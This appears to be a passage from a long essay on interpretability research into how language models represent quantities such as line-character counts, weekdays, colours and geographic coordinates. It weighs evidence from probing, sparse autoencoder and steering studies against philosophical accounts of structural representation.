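In code, some of the counting heads sometimes attend to the characters "@@" instead of the previous line break. Git, a program that records changes to files, uses "@@" to mark the start of a changed section. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the length of the lines. The heads then attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

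To see whether any odd insertion would do this, they tried 180 two-character sequences in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, but a line break usually remained the top prediction. A few, mostly sequences common in code or used as separators, such as ">>", had a much larger effect. The effect tended to be larger when the counting heads attended more to the sequence.

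The same trick worked when the researchers asked the model which of two lines was shorter. The model tended to judge a line containing "@@" by the length of the text after the marker, as if the count had started there. These errors are good evidence for the proposed mechanism because the researchers predicted them from what the heads attend to.

### Other models

Several open models have a similar curve. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and measured how well models predicted the line breaks and how well a linear probe could read the character count. The table gives results for some of the models. The accuracy given for GPT-2 covers several model sizes.

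| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | R² of the best probe for the count | Variation among average vectors that three dimensions explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.87 | 93.9% |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.72 | 97.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.85 | 95.3% |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.74 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3% to 19.7% | 0.36 | 78.8% |

The largest GPT-2 did much worse than Pythia 410M, which is smaller, so T-Tech suspects that the formatting of the training text matters more than size. A probe reads the count about equally well from both Pythia models, but the smaller one predicts barely half as many breaks correctly, so a model can represent a quantity without fully using it, as with GPT-2's calendar circles.

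In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma and Qwen, T-Tech found that the curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters. This is very close to their chosen width of 150, so the period may depend more on the range of counts they measured than on the models. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, measured the same period in Llama over counts up to 150. When they extended the range to 300, the curve didn't make a second turn in the dimensions they had fitted, and a helix described it poorly.

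Todd and colleagues also tested whether Llama uses the curve. Removing three dimensions at layer 5 raised the average error at a width of 150 from 7.6 to 22.5 characters, while removing three random dimensions had no effect. They then trained a small addition to the model that moved its count vectors towards an ideal helix, without training it to predict line breaks. This lowered the average error over all widths from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the line breaks.

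This result is better evidence that the count matters than that the helix does. Moving the counts towards evenly spaced points on a straight line lowered the error almost as far, to 8.4. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. The training must therefore have improved something outside the helix's three dimensions as well.

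Llama 3.1 70B also makes this comparison by attention. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked it to write sentences with a given number of words. Three heads in layer 18 responded to how close the sentence was to its target length, each most strongly over a different range. When the prompt instead contained random strings of equal length, the model stored that length at the mark that closed each string. Replacing the activations at these marks with those from prompts with shorter strings made the model predict that the next string would end at roughly the shorter length.

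In these heads, the keys for target length and the queries for current position lie on matching curves, with the same ringing as in Claude. For two of the three heads, a query is most similar to the key for the same number. In hand-picked examples, Dunefsky and colleagues also found that the heads' output signals an approaching end in tweets, DNA sequences and the cells of text tables. Two of the three researchers had worked on the Claude study, so this isn't an independent replication. But the patching shows that the model uses the stored length on a task unrelated to line breaks.

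### Does the gap between count and width represent anything?

Shea distinguishes organised families from structural representations, in which a relation between vehicles itself represents something. Gurnee and colleagues don't discuss this distinction, but the argument here applies it to their results.

The counts form an organised family, since one rule sets the position of every count and each token has only one count. Shea describes the members of such a family as occurring on different occasions. This fits the bee dance, where no bee compares two dances. But in line-breaking, a count and a width are active at the same time, at different tokens, and the boundary heads respond to how far apart the two vectors are. This distance corresponds to the space left on the line, which neither vector specifies alone. Later layers use the result to determine whether to break the line, so the case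 seems to meet the conditions for a structural representation.

One objection is that the character count and the line width belong to two families, since their directions have little in common until the head's matrices align them. On Shea's account, organised families that interact form a processing structure, as in his three-neuron adder. The boundary heads would then work like a neuron that subtracts one firing rate from another, and the content "eight characters left" would belong to their output, which does have its own curve.

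But a separate output doesn't settle the question. A person who measures the distance between two dots on a map also ends up with a number, even though the distance between the dots already represented the distance between the towns. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs*, a commentary on Shea's views, discusses contour maps, where the closeness of the lines represents how steep the ground is. Likewise, before a boundary head acts, Claude has the space remaining only as a relation between two vectors.

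The comparison with a map fails in other ways. The distance between two dots on a map is the same for everyone who measures it, but each boundary head applies its own rotation, so whether a count and a width are aligned depends on the head. The head's weights also determine which inner product matters, so researchers don't have to choose one, as Park and colleagues did. A map also shows how each place relates to many others, while a boundary head compares the count only with a width.

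It seems most reasonable to say that the boundary heads use a very simple structural representation, with two parts and one relation. Anyone who accepts this should probably accept that the subtracting neuron uses one too. Shea could exclude both by requiring a larger set of parts that are all related to one another, but his definition doesn't include this requirement.

The edits in Claude don't show whether the heads depend on the order of the counts, which Artiga's test would address. Like the weekday edits in Mistral, they don't rule out a lookup table, here with a separate entry for each pair of count and width. For 150 counts and 150 widths, that table would have 22,500 entries. But if both curves occupy about six dimensions, a head's matrices can compare them using only 6 × 6 = 36 independent numbers. That is far too few for an arbitrary table, so the heads almost certainly rely on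 the regular arrangement of the two curves.

Todd and colleagues came close to a direct test on calendar questions, using the circles on which Llama adds numbers. Training the model to move its numbers to randomly assigned positions on those circles lowered accuracy from 36.3% to 10.2%, while training with the correct positions raised it to 73.3%. They don't report the same test for line-breaking, which would involve shuffling the counts along the curve and checking whether the boundary heads still detect the end of a line.

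## What the measuring methods can miss or invent

Evidence for organised families usually comes from measuring angles between feature directions, training sparse autoencoders or steering. Each method can suggest a family that the network doesn't use, or miss one that it does. The first problem with measuring angles is that it assumes each feature has only one direction.

### Storing a feature and reading it

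In the example of the French recipe, the tilted cooking direction w interfered with the French direction u, so projecting the recipe's vector, (1.2, 3.4, 2.4), onto u gave 3.44 instead of 2. This error arises only because we read the French part along the direction that stores it. A unit in the next layer could instead have the weights

b = (0.780, 0.665, −0.499)

Apart from rounding, b has a dot product of 1 with u and 0 with w, so its dot product with the recipe's vector is 2. The directions for French and cooking are still 61 degrees apart, but they no longer interfere.

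*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives each feature i two vectors, a storage vector aᵢ and a reading vector bᵢ. To read the feature accurately, bᵢ · aᵢ must be close to 1 and bᵢ · aⱼ close to 0 for every other feature j. Neither condition includes the angle between two storage vectors.

Garg and colleagues use this freedom to construct an extreme case. They start with one vector cᵢ per feature, all nearly at right angles to each other, and then add a multiple of one shared vector a* to every storage vector and of another, b*, to every reading vector:

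aᵢ = cᵢ + λa*, bᵢ = cᵢ + λb*

Take two features in four dimensions, with λ = 3 and exact right angles:

a₁ = (1, 0, 3, 0), a₂ = (0, 1, 3, 0)

b₁ = (1, 0, 0, 3), b₂ = (0, 1, 0, 3)

Reading is perfect, since b₁ · a₁ is 1 and b₁ · a₂ is 0. Yet the two storage vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and so do the two reading vectors. The storage and reading vectors of the same feature have a cosine similarity of only 0.1. Increasing λ brings the storage vectors arbitrarily close together. The construction also works for very many features, because the number of dimensions it needs still grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

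The two features could be "in French" and "mentions a teapot". The similarity between their storage vectors comes entirely from a*, which is the same for every feature, so someone who measured only the angle between the vectors would wrongly conclude that the features are closely related. Subtracting the average of many storage vectors would remove a*, but it could also remove shared parts that have meaning, such as the goodness that "kind" and "beautiful" may have in common.

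Long vectors make this possible. Suppose that features range from −1 to 1, that reading is perfect and that no storage or reading vector is longer than γ. The cosine similarity of two storage vectors can then be at most

√(1 − 1/γ⁴)

For γ = 1, the largest similarity allowed is 0, and each feature's storage and reading vectors must be identical. Raising γ to just 1.1 allows a similarity of 0.56, an angle of about 56 degrees. In the four-dimensional example, all the vectors have length 3.16.

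The result shows that this is possible but isn't evidence that trained models do it. Training may favour shorter vectors, because a reading vector of length 3.16 picks up 3.16 times as much random noise as one of length 1. Still, sparse autoencoders learn different weights for reading an entry and for reconstructing from it. Garg and colleagues note that this has caused confusion about which weights are a feature's true direction, and they answer that a feature has both.

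The quantity bᵢ · aⱼ measures how strongly a unit that reads one feature responds to the other. It is a better test than an angle of whether later layers treat the two features alike, and it doesn't depend on the choice of inner product, as an angle does.

### Overlap that follows the data

Directions can also be close because the properties they represent tend to occur together. Suppose a layer has one dimension left for two properties, such as beauty and softness. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is r. If the layer stores only beauty and later layers estimate softness from it, the total squared error is 1 − r². If the layer stores the sum of the two and later layers estimate each as half of the sum, the total squared error is 1 − r.

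When the two properties have a correlation of 0.6, sharing the dimension lowers the error from 0.64 to 0.4. When they are uncorrelated, the error is 1 whether or not they share it. When the correlation is −0.6, storing their difference works best, which puts the two properties in opposite directions.

So overlap can result from crowding and still be meaningful. The shortage of dimensions forces some properties to overlap, and correlations in the data determine which ones can do so with the least harm to the model's performance. The spillover between scales of meaning might arise this way, unlike the angles in the pentagon that Elhage and colleagues found.

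This calculation assumes that later layers read the properties linearly. If most properties are usually absent and a ReLU removes small or negative readings, overlap does the most harm when both properties are present. Correlated properties may then be the worst ones to put close together. Correlated things also aren't necessarily alike. Texts often mention doctors and hospitals together, but a hospital isn't a kind of doctor. An angle that matches how often two words occur together may therefore be weak evidence of how alike the things are.

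### How a dictionary divides a curve

Sparse autoencoders were designed to find separate directions, so it isn't obvious what they do with a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes.

In "capture", a small group of dictionary entries spans the space that contains the curve, and the same entries are active at every point, in different amounts. In "shattering", each entry covers its own stretch of the curve, and few are active at once. In "dilution", many overlapping entries are active at each point, more than are needed to span the space.

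The weekday circle takes up about three dimensions, two for the day and one for how strongly a weekday is present. Three entries could capture it, with each day activating them in different proportions, so no single entry would mean "Monday". If the autoencoder shattered the circle instead, it might have seven entries, one for each day. With dilution, dozens of entries might respond to overlapping sets of days.

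Bhalla and colleagues prove that an autoencoder captures a curve lying in k dimensions if it meets three conditions. It must reconstruct the curve accurately, and its dictionary must contain k directions that span those dimensions. No two directions in the dictionary may have a cosine similarity of 1/(2k − 1) or more, which is 0.2 for three dimensions and about 0.09 for six. These conditions are strict for a dictionary with tens of thousands of entries. The proof also assumes an ideal procedure for choosing which entries to use, whereas a real autoencoder chooses them in a single step.

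To see what training produces, the researchers made artificial data from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips. Each data point was the sum of points on four of these shapes in a 128-dimensional space. They trained autoencoders with 512 entries and varied how many could be active at once, from 3 to 25.

When very few entries were active, unrelated shapes had to share them, and when many were active, the autoencoder spread each shape across redundant entries. It captured the shapes best at about 4 active entries, but statistics of which entries were active together separated the shapes most cleanly at about 8 to 16. The second range is closer to what we'd expect, because four of these shapes together take up about ten dimensions on average. The same data was divided differently depending on the number of active entries the researchers chose.

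They then trained autoencoders of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and examined curves for variables such as temperature, age, years and weekdays. No compact group of entries represented any of these curves. Adding entries to a reconstruction kept improving it even when there were already many more entries than the dimensions the curve occupied, which is a sign of dilution. For years, most autoencoders had some entries that responded to the last digit, and so repeated every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. For weekdays, the entries favoured particular days, but the shape of the region that activated each entry depended on the autoencoder's design.

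### Similar directions may not belong together

Engels and colleagues found the weekday and month circles by grouping dictionary entries with high cosine similarity. This method works if an autoencoder places entries along a curve, with small angles between neighbours. It can miss the curve if the entries instead span the space that contains it, because those entries can be at right angles to each other.

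Bhalla and colleagues compared cosine similarity with four other ways of grouping entries. One was an Ising model, which physicists originally developed for magnets. For each input, sᵢ is 1 if entry i is active and −1 if it isn't, and the model gives a pattern of activity the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

where the first sum runs over pairs of entries. The number hᵢ accounts for how often an entry is active overall. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if two entries tend to be active together, after allowing for all the others, and negative if each tends to be active when the other isn't. Capture should produce positive couplings, shattering negative ones and dilution a mixture.

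Researchers tested the five measures on nine dictionary entries, three each for colours, weekdays and temperature, which they had selected using known labels. The Ising couplings clearly separated the three groups, as did the probability that one entry is active given that another is, but cosine similarity did not. The test is small, but it shows that the angle between two dictionary directions, which cosine similarity measures, is an unreliable guide to whether they describe the same variable.

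The Ising method, applied to a whole dictionary without labels, recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias. It also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

Strong couplings don't prove that entries form an organised family either. The members of an organised family exclude one another, but so do labels, such as the vervet monkeys' alarm calls. A set of entries with strong negative couplings could be a curve that the autoencoder has cut into pieces, or a list of alternatives.

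### Does splitting reveal a family?

When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, an entry often splits into several more specific ones. This is called feature splitting. The larger dictionary may have found real subdivisions, but an autoencoder will also split a smooth curve with no subdivisions.

Suppose an autoencoder may use only one dictionary entry at a time to reconstruct points spread evenly around a circle centred on zero. With 4 evenly spaced entries, the average squared error is 18% of the squared radius. With 8 it is 5%, and with 16 it is 1.3%. Because more entries reduce the error, the number of entries depends on the size of the dictionary, and the boundaries between them don't match any boundaries in the data.

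If the circle instead contains seven tight clusters, seven entries are enough and further splitting gains almost nothing. Researchers can therefore train dictionaries of several sizes and check whether a family of entries keeps splitting, which may mean it describes a continuous variable, or stops at seven, which may mean it describes seven separate states.

But this test can mislead in both directions. Entries for separate states can keep splitting by context, for instance into Mondays in diaries and Mondays in news reports. Splitting can also stop for a continuous variable, because the dictionary uses its remaining entries for more common properties. For example, Claude's character count is continuous for practical purposes, but dictionaries of different sizes divided its curve into similar ranges.

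A better check is whether the underlying shape stays the same when the entries change. Bhalla and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on the same model's activations. The autoencoders' directions matched poorly, but their responses to points along one curve agreed strongly. This is evidence that the arrangement the entries describe together is really in the activations, even though the individual entries depend on the autoencoder.

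### Entries with more than one dimension

If dividing a curve is a side effect of using one direction per entry, an alternative is to let an entry cover a larger space. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, do this by replacing each entry's dot product with a sum of squared dot products. For a circle in the plane of two perpendicular directions v₁ and v₂ of length 1, an entry can compute

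z = (v₁ · x)² + (v₂ · x)²

On a circle of radius 2, z is 4 at every point, so one entry responds equally to all the weekdays. A researcher can project the activation vector onto v₁ and v₂ to see which day it represents.

They trained three versions on the small language model Qwen 3.5 0.8B. The first allowed one direction per entry, the second a sparse combination of directions, and the third any combination. The second version reconstructed the activations better than the first in every layer they tested, and the third did better still. More flexible entries should reconstruct better anyway, so this is only weak evidence for curved families. In the second version, five dimensions described most entries well, and many entries were close to one-dimensional.

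The method can also group directions that don't form a family. If v₁ stands for French and v₂ for cooking, the same formula gives an entry that responds to either. Dooms and colleagues found that directions that looked unrelated, like these, often shared an entry. In a more suggestive entry, the word "drug" lay between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol, but the researchers picked out such examples by inspecting plots.

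Stability followed the same pattern as in ordinary sparse autoencoders. When only the strength of the sparsity penalty changed, individual entries agreed by 15% to 50%, while the overall space they described agreed by more than 90% at similar penalties. The researchers haven't yet tested whether changing these entries in a running model changes its output.

### Moving from Wednesday to Thursday

Interventions can show whether a model uses a structure found in its activations, but the result depends on how the intervention is done. Bhalla and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along the weekday curve. They averaged the layer-19 vectors for each day, chose evenly spaced points between the averages for neighbouring days, and moved the vector of a prompt to each point in turn. The prompt asked what day it was. As they moved the vector from Wednesday to Thursday, the probabilities of the two answers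 changed smoothly.

A smooth change in probability from one word to another is weak evidence that the model treats them as related. Suppose Thursday's score starts 5 points below Wednesday's and rises steadily until it is 5 points above. Counting only these two days, Thursday's probability goes from 0.7% to 8%, 50%, 92% and 99.3%. We'd see the same smooth rise between two unrelated words, such as "teapot" and "Matterhorn". Bhalla and colleagues don't report testing unrelated words as a control.

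Moving in a straight line from Wednesday to Friday would reveal more. On a circle of radius 1, the halfway point has a dot product of 0.62 with Thursday and 0.39 with both Wednesday and Friday. If later layers use the circle, "Thursday" should become the most likely answer, even though the researcher never used Thursday's vector. If the days are only labels, Wednesday and Friday should tie. The test should start in an early layer because the vectors for output words may also lie in a circle. In that case, the final step could produce "Thursday" even if no earlier computation relied on the order of the days.

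### A straight line that widens the prediction

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved steering on a variable that does have values in between. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number roughly matched the distribution. They changed the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, keeping the spread (the standard deviation) at 100, and the activation vectors formed a smooth curve.

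They then tried to move the model's prediction from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. The straight method, which adds half the difference between the average vectors for 300 and 700, moved the mean as intended but made the predictions much more spread out. Following the curve moved the mean while keeping the spread close to 100.

It isn't obvious why the straight method should fail here. For a normal distribution with mean μ and a spread of 100, the score of a number n is −(n − μ)²/20,000, plus a constant. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

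−((n − 500)² + 40,000)/20,000

The 40,000 is the same for every n, so it has no effect on the probabilities. Dropping it leaves exactly the distribution with a mean of 500 and a spread of 100. The model's final step computes scores by dot products, so points on a straight line between two last-layer vectors should have scores averaged in this way, apart from rescaling.

The model's scores must therefore differ from the ideal ones, possibly because the model gives distant numbers more probability than a normal distribution would. Suppose no score can be more than 4 below the highest. Halfway along the line, 300, 500 and 700 then all score −2, and the prediction is nearly flat between 300 and 700. If this explanation is right, the curve partly reflects how the model handles unlikely numbers, and a variable with such a simple structure wouldn't otherwise need a curve.

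The comparison also favours the curved method, because the curve was fitted to vectors that included those for a mean of 500, while the straight method used only the two ends. Fitting the curve without the means from 400 to 600, and then steering to 500, would test whether it works for means it was not fitted to.

A straight line that produces wide predictions might still pass through states that the model normally uses to represent uncertainty. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the numbers in a list from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700 partway through, the model's predictions widened too. The predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the spread took about 300 tokens to return to normal.

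### When the same vector has different effects

Sarfati and colleagues also steered with the weights of probes trained to recognise each mean. Adding the difference between the probes for 700 and 300 again widened the predictions. Following a smooth path through the probe weights kept the spread near 100, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

Probe weights are reading vectors, which helps explain why they can be poor steering vectors. In the four-dimensional example, adding the storage vector a₁ raises the reading for the first feature by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Adding the reading vector b₁ raises the first by 10 and the second by 9. Steering with the weights of a perfectly accurate probe can therefore change an unrelated feature almost as much as the intended one.

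A steering vector can also work on some inputs and fail on others because the family is curved. If the seven weekdays lie at equal angles around a unit circle, with Monday at 0 degrees, the vector from Monday to Tuesday is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this vector to Friday, at 206 degrees, gives a point at 165 degrees, which is closest to Thursday. The vector therefore moves Friday back by almost a day instead of forward by one.

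The seven steps from each day to the next add up to zero, so their average can't be used to move from one day to the next. But rotating the plane by about 51 degrees moves every day forward by one. Someone who tried only fixed vectors would wrongly conclude that the model has no consistent way to represent "the next day".

The result also depends on the size of the push. Sarfati and colleagues cite earlier findings that small pushes can have almost no effect and that large ones can make the output meaningless. A single attempt, whether it succeeds or fails, is therefore weak evidence about whether a family exists.

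### Controls for a claim of organisation

Different controls help to rule out different explanations.

| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle which content goes with which vector | The vectors are close because of crowding or a part they all share | Shuffled word pairs in the study by Fournier and colleagues |
| Change the dictionary's size, sparsity and design | The tool created the divisions | The comparison of autoencoders by Bhalla and colleagues |
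| Leave out some members and predict their positions | The fitted shape is only a list of points | The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to 80% of the numbers |
| Make an equally large change outside the family's dimensions | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect | The random dimensions that Todd and colleagues removed from Llama |
| Rearrange the members but keep each one recognisable | The network looks up each member separately | The random positions on number circles that Todd and colleagues trained Llama to use |

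The last control is the closest to Artiga's test and the hardest to carry out. A network that has always worked with one arrangement may fail on a new one because the new one is unfamiliar, even if the network treats the members as labels. Researchers therefore need to let the later layers retrain, as in the proposed experiment with shuffled digits.

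## Whether models represent the world through maps of places, dates and colours

Many language models learn only from text. Places, dates and colours are outside that text, unlike the number of characters in a line. Even so, a model's vectors for cities or colour words partly match the arrangement of the cities or colours themselves. Three studies from 2021 to 2023 measured this match and began to test whether models use it. Philosophers disagree about whether the match means that the vectors represent the world.

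### Colour words and perceived colours

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues compared language models' vectors for colour words with colours as people see them. They used a survey in which 51 speakers of American English named 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the samples given that name and located the average in CIELAB, a standard colour space with axes for lightness, red to green, and blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly tracks how different they look.

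The word vectors came from BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, transformers that learn by filling in missing words or spotting replaced ones. The researchers put every colour word in the same set of sentences, such as "the skirt is violet". They then made two tables of the similarity between each pair of colours, one from the vectors and one from CIELAB, and used Kendall's τ to measure how well the tables agreed on order. The tables agree on a comparison if, for example, both rate violet as closer to purple than to olive. Kendall's τ is the share of comparisons on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

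BERT's best layer scored 0.24, meaning the tables agreed on about 62% of comparisons. The correlation was no longer significant after the researchers shuffled the colours, so the match is real but weak. Methods that don't use a transformer also produce it. Vectors from fastText, a method similar to word2vec, scored 0.23, and counts of which words occur within three words of each other scored 0.17.

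A second test looked more impressive. A linear map from BERT's vectors to CIELAB explained up to 76 percentage points more of the variation than a map fitted to shuffled colours. But this test used one vector for each colour sample, which was the weighted average of the vectors for the names people had given it. If 30 people called a sample "blue" and 21 called it "green", its vector was

(30 × blue + 21 × green) / 51

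A map that sends "blue" to a typical blue and "green" to a typical green sends this mixture to a point between them, which is roughly where the sample belongs. This works whatever the angle between the two word vectors, so it would also work for 18 arbitrary labels. Much of the score may therefore come from how people named the samples, which would explain why the word counts did nearly as well, at 70 to 72 points. Shuffling the samples' colours doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between the samples' colours and their names.

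In Abdou and colleagues' comparison of tables, colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army", fitted worse, and those that more often directly modify a noun fitted better. Words that occurred more often in statements like "the banana is yellow" fitted no better, although such statements might seem the best way to learn about colour from text. In preliminary tests, models that had also learned from images or video gave similar results. All this suggests that the match comes from how people use colour words. The researchers didn't intervene on the models, so the study can't show whether the models use the arrangement.

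### Reading coordinates and dates from Llama

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of places and dates in the activations of existing Llama 2 and Pythia models. They ran the names of places, people and works through each model and saved the activation vector at the last token of the name. Without changing the model, they then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or date, from these vectors. The table shows how much of the variation the probes explained for names not used to train them, in the smallest and largest Llama 2 models.

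| Names | Number of names | R², 7B model | R², 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines, by publication date | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

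Probes became more accurate through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes were barely more accurate than linear ones. Asking the model for a place's location before giving its name made almost no difference. Putting ten random tokens before the name reduced the probes' accuracy.

These results have the same weakness as the linear map for colours, and Gurnee and Tegmark point it out themselves. A model might have a separate direction for each country, all at right angles, and no information about where the countries are. A probe could still learn to add 46 to the predicted latitude for "in France" and 36 for "in Japan". It would place every French town at the centre of France and would nevertheless score well. If countries' latitudes have a standard deviation of 25 degrees, and places within a country have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, then R² for latitude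 is

25² / (25² + 5²) = 0.96

The geography would be in the probe and not in the model.

To test whether the model had only perpendicular labels for countries, they left out one country at a time when training the probe. If it did, a probe that had never seen a French place would have learned nothing about the direction for France. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In the 70-billion-parameter model, leaving out a place's country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to put an unseen country in the right general direction but not in the right spot. For boroughs of New York, the error rose from 0.26 to 0.43, which is close to chance. For historical figures, leaving out a whole century barely raised the error, from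 0.115 to 0.119.

So the model has more than unrelated country labels, but Gurnee and Tegmark call the evidence weak because broader labels could also explain it. A label for "in Europe" would be enough to put France in roughly the right place. They suspect that models locate each place as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales. The dates are better evidence for an organised family of directions, since the probe could place historical figures from a century left out of its training data almost as well as any others.

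They also found single units whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they fixed the activation of one such unit at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a work "was written in 19…". This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. The result shows that the model uses the unit when it predicts dates, but three works are a small sample. They reported no similar test of a map of places in the main part of the study.

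### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried to test whether models use their information about places. They trained probes to read the coordinates of cities from the activations of two smaller models, GPT-Neo and DeBERTa-v2. They then changed a city's activation vector in many small steps, each bringing the probe's reading closer to the true coordinates. Reversing the steps moved the reading away.

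They first checked the effect on a classifier they had trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Moving GPT-Neo's vectors towards the true coordinates made the classifier more accurate, moving them away made it less accurate, and adding random noise had no effect. When they moved Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though not by enough to change the answer. If the countries were just unrelated labels, there would be no reason for Brazil's score to rise with its neighbour's. But the researchers trained the classifier themselves, so this doesn't show that GPT-Neo responds to location in the same way.

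Chen and colleagues had GPT-Neo complete sentences of the form "Paris is located in the country of". Eighty steps towards the true coordinates raised its accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points, while eighty steps away from them lowered it almost to zero. They suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates couldn't help much.

The size of the steps could also explain the result. If the probe's error is squared, each step is proportional to the remaining error. Suppose each step changes the error by 10%. Eighty steps towards the target then multiply the error by 0.9⁸⁰, or about 0.0002, and the vector settles, while eighty steps away multiply it by 1.1⁸⁰, or about 2,000. Moving a vector that far from its usual position might ruin any prediction, even if the direction of the push had nothing to do with geography. A push of the same size in a random direction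 would help to separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues report no such control for this test.

*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to find three dimensions that encode where an object is, then steered a model by adding vectors along them. Asked where the object was, the model gave the intended answer in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right" and in 5 for "behind". The model's answers therefore depend on these dimensions, though much less reliably for depth. But the researchers added the vectors just before the model answered, so the steering may have made words such as "above" more likely without changing where the model represented the object as being.

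### The octopus and the telegraph

Some philosophers treat such findings as conclusive evidence that models represent the world. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the close match between Gurnee and Tegmark's plots and real geography demonstrates that the model has learned coherent representations of space and time. Others doubt that a model with access only to text could represent anything other than text.

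Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known case for this doubt in 2020. They imagined two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, who talk by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. Its replies may be apt, but it has had no way to connect the signal "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller think a language model is in the same position.

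Anders Søgaard, who also worked on the colour study, replied in 2023 that the way people use words reflects the world, so patterns among words may be enough to work out what they refer to. Suppose the octopus's vectors for the names of three islands are 1, 3 and 3.5 units apart, and it then finds a chart of three islands 10, 30 and 35 kilometres apart. Only one way of matching names to islands preserves the relative distances, so the octopus could tell which is which without anyone pointing them out. With more items, even a rough resemblance between the two arrangements could be enough.

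This shows how much information the arrangement carries. But someone still has to supply the chart and match the vectors to it. A sceptic can agree that the octopus's vectors matched the chart all along and still deny that they represented the islands before the octopus found the chart.

### When a correspondence counts

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, assumes for the sake of argument that structural correspondence can help to determine what internal states represent. Correspondences are very easy to find, so correspondence alone is not enough, and he asks what else would have to be true of a language model for its internal states to represent the world.

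The mathematician Max Newman made this objection in 1928 to Bertrand Russell, who had argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that if any relation will do, saying that some things have a certain structure tells us hardly anything except how many there are. For example, we could label three pebbles "Paris", "Lyon" and "Nice", and define a relation that holds between two pebbles if the cities on their labels are less than 400 kilometres apart. The pebbles would then correspond to the map of France, even if they were lying in a heap.

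The studies of colours and places largely avoid this problem. The relations they tested, such as distance or position along a direction, were chosen in advance, and the match disappeared when the colours were shuffled. The correspondences are therefore unlikely to be coincidences, but they may play no part in what the model does.

Williams, following Shea, argues that a correspondence counts as representation only if the system exploits it. The first of two conditions for this is that processing must be sensitive to the relation between the internal states. Suppose the neurons in someone's brain differed slightly in colour, and these differences happened to match some pattern in the person's surroundings. The colours wouldn't represent that pattern, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron.

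Second, the match has to help explain why the system succeeds at what it does. Suppose the distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain happened to match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. The frog's brain might well respond to the distances between its activity patterns when the frog catches a fly. But the frog doesn't represent the asteroids, because they have nothing to do with its success in catching the fly.

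Williams cites the vector that turns countries into capitals in GPT-2 as a hint that language models could meet the first condition. He speculates that the model computes the step from France to Paris and applies it to Poland, although no known component does this. The boundary heads in Claude are a better example, because they respond to how far apart two vectors are. But the character count and line width they compare are both properties of text, so they don't show whether models represent the wider world through maps.

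### The world or the text about it

The second condition is harder for a language model to meet, because the model's success might be explained by how its vectors match text rather than how they match the world. "Turquoise" and "navy" occur in partly similar sentences, and the vectors could match this pattern. Since the text also reflects which colours are alike, the vectors would then match the colours too, but only as a side effect.

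This rival explanation has good support. Karkada and colleagues derived the circle of months and a rough map of US states from how often words occur together, and word counts came close to matching BERT on colours. Still, which correspondence the model uses depends on what counts as success, and therefore on the model's task.

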